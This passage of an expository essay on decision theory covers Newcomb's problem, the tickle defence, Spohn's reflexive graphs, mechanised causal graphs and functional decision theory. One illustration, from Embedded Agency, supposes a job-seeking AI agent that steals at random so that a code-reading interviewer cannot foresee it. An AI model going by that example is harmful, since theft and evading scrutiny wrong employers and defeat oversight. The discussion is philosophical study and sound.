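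Hájek rejects several of these steps. Rational agents can doubt their own rationality. An agent can also be certain that it will choose rationally before it has worked out which option is rational, and working this out is the purpose of deliberating. And a diner who is certain to order red wine is still able to order white.

He also points to consequences of the thesis. Suppose a man is deciding between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes that his wife will be worried if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he cannot have a probability for going to Iraq, he cannot have one for her being worried either. Or suppose that in the afternoon a diner gives a probability of one half to ordering red wine. Under the thesis, she would lose this probability when she started to deliberate and regain it when she had decided, although Bayesians hold that people should revise their probabilities only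 in response to evidence.

Spohn once offered a further argument, based on betting. The odds at which people will bet on something usually show how probable they think it is. But someone offered a bet on her own act will take it whenever the prize makes that act her best option, whatever the odds, so her betting reveals no probability. Hájek answers that bets measure probability poorly when they interfere with the event. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but would be much less confident if a million dollars depended on it.

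In reply to the argument from economy, Hájek says that some decision theories do use the probabilities of acts. Death in Damascus, a problem that Gibbard and Harper introduced to decision theory, supports him. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) discusses a version in which Death, who is good at predicting where people will be, tells Tereza that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo.

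| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

If p is the probability that Death will be in Damascus, staying is worth 10(1 − p) and fleeing is worth 10p − 1, so causal decision theory recommends fleeing if p is above 0.55 and staying if it is below that. But if Tereza is sure that Death predicts both acts with 99% accuracy, any value she gives p also commits her to a probability that she will stay, so she cannot apply the rule without in effect predicting her own choice. On Gallow's account, Lewis's pauper was in the same position, because the value of armour depended on how likely he was to buy it. Spohn's argument works for Newcomb's problem, where taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever the predictor predicted, but not for every choice.

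In *Heart of DARCness* (2019), Liu and Price defend part of Levi's thesis. They point out that people often have gaps in their probabilities. At lunchtime Miss Marple is 75% confident that the butler did it. She then learns something new and paces the garden, working out what it means. It would be misleading to say that she is still 75% confident, but she has no new figure yet. Choosing also takes time, and while the agent is choosing, its expectations about its own act are suspended in a similar way.

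Liu and Price find a deeper reason in the work of philosopher Richard Moran. If you ask me whether I believe it is raining, I look out of the window rather than examine my own mind. Similarly, if you ask me what I am about to do, I consider what I have reason to do. They imagine a guest whose landlady asks at breakfast whether he will have toast and whether he expects to order toast today. He can answer the second question only by answering the first.

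Liu and Price concede that an agent may keep a record of its earlier expectations, and that someone could call this record a credence. They therefore regard much of the dispute as verbal. In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019), they argue that even Joyce, who rejects Levi's thesis, disagrees with Levi mainly about terms. Joyce also thinks it is always a fallacy to infer that one should do something from the fact that one is likely to do it. Vavova (2016), in *Deliberation and Prediction*, agrees with Hájek about some of the arguments he criticises, but thinks he overlooks the best one and the puzzle behind it.

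The dispute is about the probability of the act, whereas evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about whether to use the probability of a full box given the act. An agent could have that conditional probability without being able to predict what it will do.

### The tickle defence

Ellery Eells argued in 1982 that evidential decision theory gives the same advice as causal decision theory to an agent that knows its own beliefs and desires. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains the idea by imagining a Newcomb chooser who feels a tickle in the left little finger if and only if the million is in the box. Once the chooser has checked for the tickle, the choice provides no further evidence about the box. Eells thought that a rational agent always has an equally good signal in its awareness of its own beliefs and desires, which philosophers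 call a metatickle.

Let C be the hidden common cause, such as the gene, let A be the act, and let T describe the agent's beliefs and desires. The argument has three steps:

- A rational agent acts on its beliefs and desires, so C can influence A only by influencing T.
- Among agents with the same beliefs and desires, A is therefore equally likely with and without C: P(A | T, C) = P(A | T, not C).
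- Independence is symmetrical, so for an agent that knows T, the act is no evidence of C, or of anything connected with the act only through C.

If the gene in the lesion story works only through a craving, an agent that notices its craving learns nothing more about the gene from smoking, so even the evidential formula favours smoking. The same reasoning favours taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Gallow reports that José Luis Bermúdez uses a related argument to deny that real people ever face a Newcomb problem. Bermúdez thinks that in realistic cases people can learn everything readily available about the prediction before they choose, so evidential and causal decision theory agree.

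Price defended evidential decision theory in *Agency and probabilistic causality* (1991) by appealing to agency. He and Peter Menzies later used the term "agent probabilities" for the probabilities involved, which are assessed from the agent's own perspective and can differ from an observer's. For Eells, the agent has so much evidence about itself that its act adds no more. Price says that from the agent's perspective there is no evidence about how it will choose. This is close to Spohn's view, except that Price keeps the evidential formula. Hájek objects that agents clearly do have such evidence, including their past choices and any slight leaning they notice in themselves.

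### When self-knowledge is not enough

The first step of Eells's argument fails if the common cause affects how the agent reasons, not only what it believes and wants. A gene that made people careless in weighing risks could lead two agents with the same beliefs and desires to act differently. Eells assumed that the agent would consider such influence negligible compared with its training and other sources of its rationality.

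The argument also assumes that the agent's act matches its choice, or at least that any slips are random. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, challenges this assumption with an example by Bas van Fraassen. Two very similar prisoners must each decide whether to inform on the other. Each does better by informing, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both kept quiet than if both informed. A prisoner who knows his own beliefs and desires may learn nothing about the other's choice from his own. But suppose either prisoner might choose one thing and do the other, and their tendencies to slip are highly correlated. A prisoner's beliefs and desires do not cause his slips, so knowing them does not remove this correlation. Evidential decision theory again recommends keeping quiet.

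A predictor who foresees slips creates the same difficulty in Newcomb's problem. Suppose a chooser knows that she has decided to take both boxes, but one time in ten her hand slips and she takes only the opaque one. The predictor is 90% accurate about what people finally do, slips included. If she ends up with one box, it contains the million with probability 0.9, so taking one box has an evidential value of $900,000. If she takes both as she decided, the value is 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $101,000. The evidential formula still ranks taking one box far above taking both, even though she knows everything about her own mind.

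Eells and Elliott Sober replied that a rational agent should treat the direction of its slips as random. They argued that applying decision theory would be pointless if the agent's act would match the prediction however it deliberated. They added that the theory becomes less appropriate as slips become less random, so evidential decision theory goes wrong only to the extent that the problem is unsuitable for it. Armendt answered that decision theory becomes pointless only when deliberation makes no difference. In the example above, the chooser's decision settles what she does nine times out of ten, so she surely has reason to deliberate.

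Another difficulty is explaining where the self-knowledge comes from. Huttegger observes that deliberation changes an agent's beliefs. As a chooser leans towards taking just one box, she becomes more confident that it is full. This changes the value of each option, which may change how she leans. Brian Skyrms showed that this process does not reliably make evidential and causal decision theory agree, even under Eells's assumptions. Huttegger drops one of those assumptions and constructs models in which the two theories agree about Newcomb's problem. He concludes that they conflict only when agents expect not to be fully effective, as in van Fraassen's example.

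Khan finds that this reconciliation does not extend to Death in Damascus. Huttegger's models lead to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem however deliberation breaks the link between act and state, but in Death in Damascus the result depends on how the link is broken. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* raises a related doubt about problems in which no option is best in every state. In its example, a filmgoer wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He also believes that he is highly suggestible and that the cinema flashes a subliminal advertisement when, and only when, it has popcorn. Unlike in Newcomb's problem, the right choice depends on how likely he thinks it is that the cinema has popcorn, so it matters what he infers from his own urges.

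### Adding the decision to the graph

Spohn follows Eells in adding the agent's state of mind to the causal graph, but reaches the opposite conclusion about Newcomb's problem. He starts with people who plan ahead. They make their later acts depend on what happens first, so those acts have causes even in the planner's own model. In his example, the ideal plan for finding lost glasses is to look in the office if they are in the office and in the fridge if they are in the fridge, but nobody can carry out this plan without knowing where the glasses are. People can make their acts depend only on what they know when they act, and Spohn thinks they always know their own decision situation, meaning the beliefs and desires that lead to an intention.

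Spohn therefore gives each act a single direct cause, which he calls a decision node and whose values are the possible decision situations. He calls the result a reflexive decision graph, because the agent uses it to reflect on its own deciding. A decision can have effects besides the act. For instance, people reveal their intentions in their faces and gestures, and other people respond.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, published in 1983, shows why this matters. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours but have no lasting effects. A brain scanner will check your intention, and the payment depends only on the scan. By noon the scan will be over, so drinking would only make you ill. If you can foresee that you won't drink, it seems you can't sincerely intend to.

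Spohn draws two graphs. In the first, you really decide only at noon:

scan → reward

decision → drinking → illness

The decision has no influence on the scan, so you should decide not to drink. In the second graph, you decide before midnight:

reward ← scan ← decision → drinking → illness

Here the decision affects both the reward and the illness. Suppose the scanner is right 95% of the time and you would pay $1,000 to avoid the illness. Deciding to drink is worth 0.95 × $10,000 − $1,000, or $8,500. Deciding not to drink is worth 0.05 × $10,000, or $500, because the scanner is wrong 5% of the time. So you should decide to drink, and then drink at noon.

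For Spohn, having decided includes intending to stick to the decision and to refuse to reconsider it. It also rules out even the thought that one might reconsider, so a person who plans to think again at noon has not yet decided.

### Two graphs for Newcomb's problem

Eells explained the predictor's success by an earlier state that influences both the prediction and the decision:

prediction ← earlier state → decision → choice

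An agent that knows its decision situation learns nothing about the earlier state from its choice, so it should take both boxes. Spohn accepts this reasoning but proposes a simpler explanation of the predictor's success, in which the decision is itself the common cause:

prediction ← decision → choice

If the predictor detects decisions with 99% accuracy, the two decisions have the same values as in the evidential calculation, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. However, every arrow in the graph represents ordinary causation. Spohn concludes that causal decision theorists should take one box. He had been a committed two-boxer since 1976, but says blaming the predictor for rewarding irrationality came to sound self-pitying to him.

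The usual graphs for Newcomb's problem have no separate variable for the decision. Spohn derives such a graph from a reflexive one by removing the decision and joining each of its causes directly to each of its effects. If the decision had effects besides the act, he draws an arrow from the act to each of them. Finally, he deletes every arrow that leads into the act, as in the intervened model.

In Eells's graph, removing the decision joins the earlier state directly to the choice, and the last step deletes this arrow. The choice then has no connection with the prediction, and the agent should take both boxes. In Spohn's graph, the same procedure gives:

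prediction ← choice

This arrow appears to run backwards in time, from today's choice to yesterday's prediction. Spohn calls it a "shadow arrow". It shows that the choice and the prediction have a common cause missing from the graph, not that the choice caused the prediction. If Spohn drew the arrow from the prediction to the choice, the last step would delete it, and the graph would no longer show that they have a common cause.

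The step from the reflexive graph to one-boxing is less secure than it looks. Spohn assumes that an agent knows its decision situation when it chooses. Given this knowledge, the agent's choice is no evidence about the prediction in either graph, because the choice and the prediction are connected only through the decision. Eells's argument for two-boxing should then apply to Spohn's graph as well. Spohn avoids this result by removing the decision, together with the agent's certainty about it, before calculating. He can justify this for an agent that is still deciding, since it cannot treat a decision it hasn't made as known. But an agent that is still deciding in front of the boxes is too late to influence the prediction.

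### When the desire itself causes cancer

Spohn supports his conclusion with a third smoking story, alongside the true one and the lesion story. In the lesion story, he gives the usual causal advice to smoke. In his new story, the desire itself causes cancer, by some route other than smoking:

cancer ← desire → smoking

Spohn says a person who knows this should not have the desire and hence should not smoke. He compares the desire to the decision in Newcomb's problem, because each causes both the act and the outcome the agent cares about.

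The advice makes sense for someone who can still avoid the desire. Suppose 50% of people with the desire get cancer, compared with 5% of people without it, and the utilities are the same as before. Acquiring the desire adds 45 percentage points to the risk, which lowers expected utility by 45, while the pleasure of smoking adds only 10. But a person who already has the desire faces a 50% risk whether or not she smokes. Abstaining would lower her expected utility by 10 without reducing her risk, unless it also weakened the desire.

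Spohn writes in *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will* that people do not choose their desires as they choose meals from a menu. He thinks they can still influence their future desires, for instance by fighting an addiction or cultivating a taste for good wine. The third story therefore supports acting early to prevent a harmful desire, but not abstaining once the desire has caused harm.

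### Deciding before facing the boxes

The argument for taking one box likewise depends on when the agent decides. In the toxin puzzle, the scientist asks for a decision before midnight, so the second graph fits the story. In Newcomb's problem, the agent usually hears about the boxes only after the predictor has filled them, so a decision made then cannot have caused the prediction.

Spohn answers that the chooser may have been committed to one-boxing all along, just by being rational, and may discover this by deliberating. The predictor could have noticed the chooser's consistent rationality and filled the box because of it. Spohn compares the commitment to a belief that a person holds without ever having thought about it, such as that no polar bears live in Africa. He admits that this "may be the weak part" of his account of Newcomb's problem, but insists that it is the only weak part and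 that his account of the toxin puzzle does not share it.

The comparison works for some people. Someone who has always kept her promises may find, when tempted, that she had never seriously considered breaking one. But people can hold the belief about polar bears without reflection because they agree about the evidence, whereas they disagree about Newcomb's problem. Someone who is still undecided about it after years of study was hardly committed to a choice from the start.

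The predictor's accuracy does not prove a commitment either, because a habit of mind that had not yet led to any decision could also have made the choice predictable. In that case Eells's graph is the right one, and causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes. Neal's version of the problem, in which the predictor fills the boxes before the final deliberation begins, rules out Spohn's graph for anyone who really decides during that deliberation.

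Suppose, however, that a chooser was committed to one-boxing and the predictor saw that she was. The opaque box is then almost certainly full, and taking both boxes would bring her $1,000 more. Spohn holds that she no longer has a decision to make, since being committed means not reconsidering. He allows that people do sometimes decide twice about the same act, as when a woman sincerely promises to marry and changes her mind two weeks later. If the chooser does reconsider, her new decision comes after the prediction and cannot affect it, so under causal decision theory she should take both boxes.

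A causal decision theorist can therefore agree with Spohn that people benefit from being committed to one-boxing before the predictor looks, and that a committed person will take one box. But Spohn's argument gives someone who reaches the boxes undecided no reason to take only one.

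## Overruling the decision rule instead of the act

A commitment to one-boxing pays because the predictor examines the agent's way of deciding before the agent acts. The intervened model used so far misses this benefit because it changes only the act, not the agent's way of deciding or the prediction. Some theorists intervene one step earlier, on the decision rule, which maps an agent's information to its act. Their freed agent still acts on its rule, but the rule does not depend on the usual influences.

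### Adding the rule to the graph

In an ordinary causal graph, the arrow from the gene to smoking shows that the gene affects smoking, but the graph leaves out the figures of 0.8 for carriers and 0.2 for non-carriers. A mechanised causal graph represents them by giving each variable an extra parent, its mechanism variable, which sets how the variable responds to its other causes. The mechanism variable for a decision is the decision rule.

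In *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), Hammond, Fox and colleagues developed these graphs for situations with several decision makers. People often choose a decision rule based on other mechanisms. For example, an employer's hiring rule may depend on how common hard-working applicants are. The graphs therefore drop the usual assumption that mechanisms are independent and allow arrows between mechanism variables, so changing one mechanism can change another.

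MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, use such an arrow to explain the predictor's success in Newcomb's problem:

prediction ← predictor's method ← decision rule → choice

The predictor's method is the mechanism variable for the prediction. The chance of a one-boxing prediction is 99% if the agent has a one-boxing rule and 1% if it has a two-boxing rule. The agent's rule replaces the vague "earlier state" in the usual graph. The rule also covers what the agent would do in situations that never arise, unlike Spohn's decision node, which stands for the beliefs and desires behind one act.

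### Three queries

Let A be the act, R the decision rule, O what the agent observes before acting, and U its utility. MacDermott and colleagues express three decision theories as three quantities to maximise:

- Evidential decision theory conditions on the act: E(U | A = a, O = o).
- Causal decision theory intervenes on the act: E(U | do(A = a), O = o).
- Functional decision theory, a newer rival to both, intervenes on the rule: E(U | do(R = r)).

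In the ordinary Newcomb problem, where the agent observes nothing about the opaque box, the first two queries give the familiar answers. Conditioning on the act favours taking one box, because the act is evidence about the rule and therefore about the prediction. Intervening on the act favours taking both, because it removes the arrow from the rule to the choice.

Intervening on the rule leaves both arrows that start from it intact. A one-boxing rule leads to a full box 99% of the time and a two-boxing rule 1% of the time, so their expected values are $990,000 and $11,000. These figures match the evidential ones, but here the rule influences the prediction, whereas in the evidential calculation the act is only a sign of what was predicted.

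### When the agent can see the million

The transparent version of Newcomb's problem separates these two calculations. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind after seeing that the second box is full. The graph gains an arrow from the prediction to the choice, because the agent sees what the predictor did.

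If the agent sees the million in the box, its act is no longer evidence about what the box contains. Conditioning and intervening on the act then give the same values, $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,001,000 for taking both, so evidential and causal decision theorists agree that the agent should take both.

A decision rule for this problem has to cover a full box and an empty one, so there are four simple rules. With a predictor who is 99% accurate, their average winnings are:

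| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | $10,010 |

The best rule is to take only one box when the million is there. An agent that follows this rule sees the million 99% of the time, and whenever it does, it leaves $1,000 behind.

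MacDermott and colleagues point out that this result requires two changes to causal decision theory. The agent must evaluate rules instead of acts, and it must stop conditioning on what it sees. If it evaluated rules but took the full box as given, it would again compare $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and take both boxes. Theorists call a theory "updateless" if it ignores the observation when evaluating rules. The agent still uses the observation afterwards, to apply the best rule.

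The problem has to specify what the predictor predicts. In some versions, it predicts only whether the agent will take one box. An agent could then make every prediction wrong by following the rule "take one box if and only if the million is missing", so no accurate predictor could exist. On the graph, the choice and the prediction would influence each other, forming a loop. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the loop by letting predictions depend on the agent's rule instead of its act.

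### What the predictor knows about the freed agent

An experimenter could find the values that causal decision theory needs by randomly assigning acts to agents in the same situation and recording what they win. MacDermott and colleagues add that the experimenter must assign the acts from outside the system, so that the predictor could not have foreseen them.

The answer depends on whether the predictor can find out the assigned acts before it fills the boxes. If the experimenter assigns the acts after the boxes are filled, full boxes are equally common in both groups, so the people who have to take both boxes win $1,000 more on average. If the predictor can find out the assignments beforehand, it fills the box for 99% of the people who have to take one box and for 1% of those who have to take both. The one-box group then wins $990,000 on average, and the two-box group wins $11,000.

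In the first experiment, the predictor knows a lot about the actual agent but nothing about the act the experimenter will impose. In an experiment on decision rules, the experimenter would instead have to assign the rules before the predictor examined anyone, so the predictor would know as much about the freed agents as about any others.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how this difference can mislead an agent that learns from its own experiments. Such an agent occasionally acts at random to find out what unfamiliar acts lead to. Suppose it applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A rare random theft may go unpunished, because the interviewer could not foresee it or dismisses it as an anomaly. An agent that steals routinely would not be hired. The experiments therefore show what happens when the agent steals unpredictably,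 which is a poor guide to what would happen if it stole routinely.

Treating the predictor as ignorant of the imposed act can also lead to odd advice. *Functional Decision Theory*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a version of Death in Damascus in which Death predicts perfectly, survival is worth $1,000,000 and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000. They also let the agent pay $1 for a truly random coin, which even Death cannot predict, and use it to decide where to go.

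Without the coin, the agent is certain to die. But under causal decision theory, the agent calculates as if Death's location were independent of its choice. On one standard account of how deliberation ends, the agent settles on a probability of 50.05% that it will stay in Damascus, and therefore that Death will be there. Staying is then worth 0.4995 × $1,000,000, or $499,500, and fleeing is worth the same. Tossing the coin is worth $499,499 because it costs $1, so the agent declines to toss it, even though doing so would give it a 50% chance of survival.

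A causal theorist cannot answer here, as they can in Newcomb's problem, that the predictor rewards irrational people, because the coin is for sale to everyone on the same terms. But the example is an objection only to combining the intervened model with this account of deliberation, and a causal theorist could change the account rather than the model.

### Sjölander's threshold

The case for intervening on rules depends on how much changing the rule would affect the prediction. Sjölander calculates how large that effect must be, again by asking how well a population would do on average if a policymaker got everyone to adopt the same theory.

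If everybody followed causal decision theory, they would all take both boxes, and if everybody followed evidential decision theory, they would all take one, provided the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be the difference that this makes to the prediction:

Δ = P(predicted to take both, if all follow causal decision theory) − P(predicted to take both, if all follow evidential decision theory).

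Following causal decision theory gains each person the $1,000 but lowers the probability of a full box by Δ, which costs Δ × $1,000,000 on average. Causal decision theory therefore does better if

Δ < $1,000 / $1,000,000 = 0.001.

A predictor's accuracy does not determine Δ. A predictor that looks only at dates of birth could be 99% accurate if older people followed evidential decision theory and younger people followed causal decision theory. But if a policymaker converted everyone to causal decision theory, the predictor would keep filling older people's boxes. Δ would be zero, and causal decision theory would do better by $1,000 per person. If the predictor instead reads brain activity that reflects the theory a person follows, its forecasts would change when people converted. With 99% accuracy before and after the conversion, Δ would be 0.98, and evidential decision theory would do better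 by $979,000 per person.

Sjölander's result extends to any theory that prescribes the same act to everyone, as long as theories that prescribe the same act produce the same predictions. His personal decision theory prescribes taking both boxes, so it does as well as causal decision theory here. A theory that prescribes randomising can do better than either. If the predictor fills the box for anyone more likely to take one box than both, people who take both boxes 49% of the time would always find the million and would average $1,000,490.

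A policymaker can use the threshold to decide which theory to promote, because the policymaker acts before the predictor examines anyone. The threshold does not settle what a person facing the boxes should do, because by then the person's theory has already had whatever influence it will have on the prediction, and taking both boxes still adds $1,000. A causal decision theorist can consistently hold that schools should teach one-boxing when Δ is above 0.001 and that their former pupils would be $1,000 richer if they took both boxes.

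### Two ways to change a copy's rule

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's examination of the agent provides a physical route from the rule to the prediction. The twin prisoner's dilemma has no such route. Two agents with identical source code sit in separate rooms and each choose to cooperate or defect. Each knows that the other runs the same code. One agent's payoffs are:

| | The twin cooperates | The twin defects |
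|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction. Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure. MacDermott and colleagues expect artificial agents to face such problems more often than people do, because other agents can copy or inspect their code.

What an intervention on the agent's rule would change depends on what counts as the rule. Under a physical reading, the rule is what this particular copy of the source code produces when a computer compiles it:

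agent's rule ← source code → twin's rule

Changing the agent's rule does not affect the source code or the twin. If the twin cooperates with probability r, cooperating is worth r × $1,000,000 and defecting is worth $1,000 more, so the agent should defect.

Under a logical reading, changing the rule means changing what the source code produces wherever anyone runs it:

agent's rule → twin's rule

The twin's rule is the same as the agent's. Each receives $1,000,000 if the rule is to cooperate and $1,000 if it is to defect, so the agent should cooperate.

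An early blog post, *Decision theory*, drew much the same distinction. It described intervening on the causal graph at the agent's act, at the physical circuitry that produces the act, or at the output of the abstract algorithm that the circuitry carries out. Intervening on the circuitry is enough to recommend one-boxing when the predictor scans the circuitry, but it recommends cooperation only if the circuitry physically affects the other player.

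| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version, box full | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on the act | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Intervene on the act | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Intervene on the rule, physical reading | One box | One box | Defect |
| Intervene on the rule, logical reading | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Under the physical reading, causal decision theory's advice can depend on when an agent is able to change its decision rule, even if its goals stay the same. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) describes an agent that can rewrite its own code. If the agent can do this before it is copied, causal decision theory recommends rewriting the code to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change. If it can do this only after it is copied, the theory recommends leaving the code alone and defecting.

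They describe a blackmailer who takes advantage of this. A researcher has an agent's original source code and a computer virus that would cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only after concluding from the code that the agent would pay. The agent could now change itself into one that refuses, and a researcher who foresaw this from the code would not release the virus. But the change has no physical effect on the code the researcher already has, so causal decision theory, even in its updateless form, assigns no benefit to refusing. Under the logical reading, the agent's decision to refuse is also the decision the researcher finds by working through the code.

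### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory adopts the logical reading. The agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. Levinstein and Soares (2020) write in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that different implementations of one function give the same output even in counterfactual cases.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both computing 6288 + 1048. If both work properly, they must show the same answer, although no signal passes between them. But if both calculators are pink, painting one green would not change the color of the other. When an agent using functional decision theory considers a different choice, it assumes that correlations like the shared answer would still hold, but not those like the shared color.

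Functional decision theory recommends smoking in the lesion story because a different output would leave the risk of cancer unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares support the distinction by imagining that someone offers a causal decision theorist two binding commitments: to take a single box, starting before the prediction, and to abstain from smoking, starting before any cancer develops. A causal decision theorist would accept the first and refuse the second, because only the first improves the outcome. Functional decision theory gives the same verdicts without anyone offering the commitments.

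Applying the theory requires a graph that shows everything that depends on the agent's algorithm. Even exact copies of the algorithm are hard to find, because another program might carry it out in a different programming language. Imperfect copies are harder still. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. One can draw the right graph from this description, with arrows to the opponent's action from the agent's algorithm and from a source of randomness. But nobody has a general method for finding such arrows from only a detailed description of the physical world.

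Experiments can, at least in principle, show the effects of physical interventions. Experimenters can assign acts, or even rules, to different people, but they cannot change an algorithm's output everywhere at once. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that followers of functional decision theory cannot yet say how they would find out what the theory requires them to know. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that this may be the theory's largest open problem.

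MacDermott and colleagues suggest that conditioning on the rule is probably an adequate substitute for intervening on it. Conditioning requires only data on how agents with different rules have fared, and it gives the same advice in all three problems above. It differs from functional decision theory mainly in disputed cases such as the smoking lesion.

### If a fixed algorithm gave a different output

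A deeper problem is what it means to suppose that a decision rule gave a different output. If the laws of nature are deterministic, it is already hard to say what would be true if an agent acted differently, since the past or the laws would have to differ. For an algorithm, the obstacle is mathematical. If a function returns "one box" for a certain input, it does so in every possible world, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336 in every possible world. Functional decision theorists still need to know what would follow if it returned "both boxes".

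Yudkowsky and Soares explain why it does not help to ask instead what would happen if the agent used a different function, even though that is possible. The predictor examined an agent with the original function. For the prediction to match the choice, one has to imagine that the predictor treats the original function as if it gave the other function's answer, which is the same impossible supposition as before.

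The five-and-ten problem, as Demski and Garrabrant present it, is a case where a simple answer can fail badly. An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own source code and can prove theorems about it. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

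One would expect it to find no such proof and take the $10. In fact, if it searches for long enough, it takes the $5. Let S be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". In formal logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of S. The agent finds it and takes the $5.
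2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of S is true. It does not take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
3. A proof of S would therefore make S true, and the agent's system of logic can prove this.
4. According to Löb's theorem, if a system can prove that a proof of S would make S true, it can also prove S.

So there is a proof of S, and an agent that searches long enough finds it and takes the $5. The agent has made no logical error, and thinking longer would not help. The claim that taking the $10 would bring it nothing is logically true, but only because the agent never takes the $10.

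Conditional probability fails for a related reason. If the agent is certain to take the $5, the probability of taking the $10 is zero, and the value of taking it is undefined. If the agent is slightly uncertain, the value is defined but may not be sensible. In an example by Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent choosing between $1 and $100 believes that it would take the $100 only if a cosmic ray had disrupted its circuits, and that it would then need a $1,000 check-up. Conditional on taking the $100, it expects to lose $900, so it takes the $1. The same objection applies to conditioning on the rule if the agent is nearly certain which rule it follows.

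An ordinary intervention solves the five-and-ten problem. The graph has one arrow, from the bill taken to the money received, and setting the act to "take the $10" yields $10. The functional decision theorist can use this graph too, but only because someone has drawn it. The hope was to use logic to find everything that depends on an algorithm, including copies and predictions nobody has listed, but the five-and-ten problem shows that ordinary logical implication cannot do this reliably.

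Soares and Fallenstein report partial success with a procedure that looks for the best outcome it can prove would follow from some choice, and then makes that choice. When it evaluates its own options, it picks the best one for which it can prove an outcome. It cannot act on a proof that depends on its not choosing an option, because choosing that option would contradict the proof. But it can go wrong when it evaluates other algorithms. Suppose a program always outputs "low", and higher outputs would win larger prizes. Since the program provably never outputs "medium", the procedure can prove that "medium" would win the largest prize, and may recommend it over "high".

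### Is the rule what the agent chooses?

Even a complete theory of logical dependence would not answer a more basic objection. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in the other. The best rule's average of $990,010 includes cases in which the first box is empty, but the agent can see that it is full, so it is choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000.

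MacAskill (2019), in *A critique of functional decision theory*, objects that functional decision theory violates Guaranteed Payoffs, his principle that someone who knows exactly what each option would bring should take the better one. A blackmail case in *Functional Decision Theory* shows how much a violation can cost. A blackmailer will ruin an agent, at a cost of $1,000,000, unless the agent pays $1,000, and sends the threat only if he predicts that the agent will pay. Suppose 0.09% of agents who would refuse receive the threat by mistake. Refusing as a rule then costs $900 on average, compared with $1,000 for paying. Functional decision theory therefore recommends refusing, even to an agent that has received the threat, knows that the blackmailer made a mistake, and will lose $1,000,000 to save $1,000.

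Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an agent who would pay in that position would receive the threat far more often. They also use an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a driver finds a hitchhiker dying in the desert and will rescue him only if she believes his promise to pay her $1,000 in the city. She can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Paying gains him nothing once he is in the city, so a hitchhiker who reasons about acts would not pay, and the driver would leave him behind. The example has the same structure as the transparent Newcomb's problem, yet many people think that the hitchhiker should pay and the Newcomb chooser should take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that such intuitions are too sensitive to presentation to count against their theory. But the hitchhiker made a promise to someone who saved his life, which gives him a moral reason to pay that the Newcomb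 chooser does not have for leaving a box.

Demski and Garrabrant describe a game without promises or near-perfect predictors. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows a low card, she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents per game on average. If she never shows her card, Bob's probability stays at one half and she loses 25 cents every game. Never showing the card is the better rule, even though showing a low card in a game she will play only once would save her 25 cents.

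Everyone can agree that Alice should commit herself to secrecy before the draw if she can. They disagree about what she should do if she draws a low card without having made a commitment. Yudkowsky and Soares think that if it is rational to make a commitment, it is also rational to act as though one had made it. They report that Simon Burgess and Joyce reject this inference and accept that a rational agent may want to bind itself in advance and yet, if it has not done so, act differently when the time comes. This position is consistent, because a commitment made before the draw changes what Alice would do with either card, but once she knows which card she has, showing it cannot change what she would have done with the other one.

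Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that followers of functional decision theory end up richer, at least in fair problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand. They concede that they cannot yet define fairness precisely. For example, someone could punish anyone who acts as a functional decision theorist would. The punishment depends only on behaviour, but followers of the theory would always receive it. Even in a clearly fair problem, followers are richer on average because of the decision rule they had when the predictor examined them, and a causal decision theorist does not dispute this.

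The objection is weaker if agents cannot be sure that what they see is real. Soares and Fallenstein note that an agent that refuses blackmail behaves as if it could not tell whether it was facing a real threat or was only part of the blackmailer's prediction. If the predictor runs a conscious simulation, as in Neal's special case, an agent that sees a full box might be the simulated one, with no million to collect. But if the predictor relies on brain scans or facial expressions and simulates nobody, the agent has no reason to doubt what it sees.
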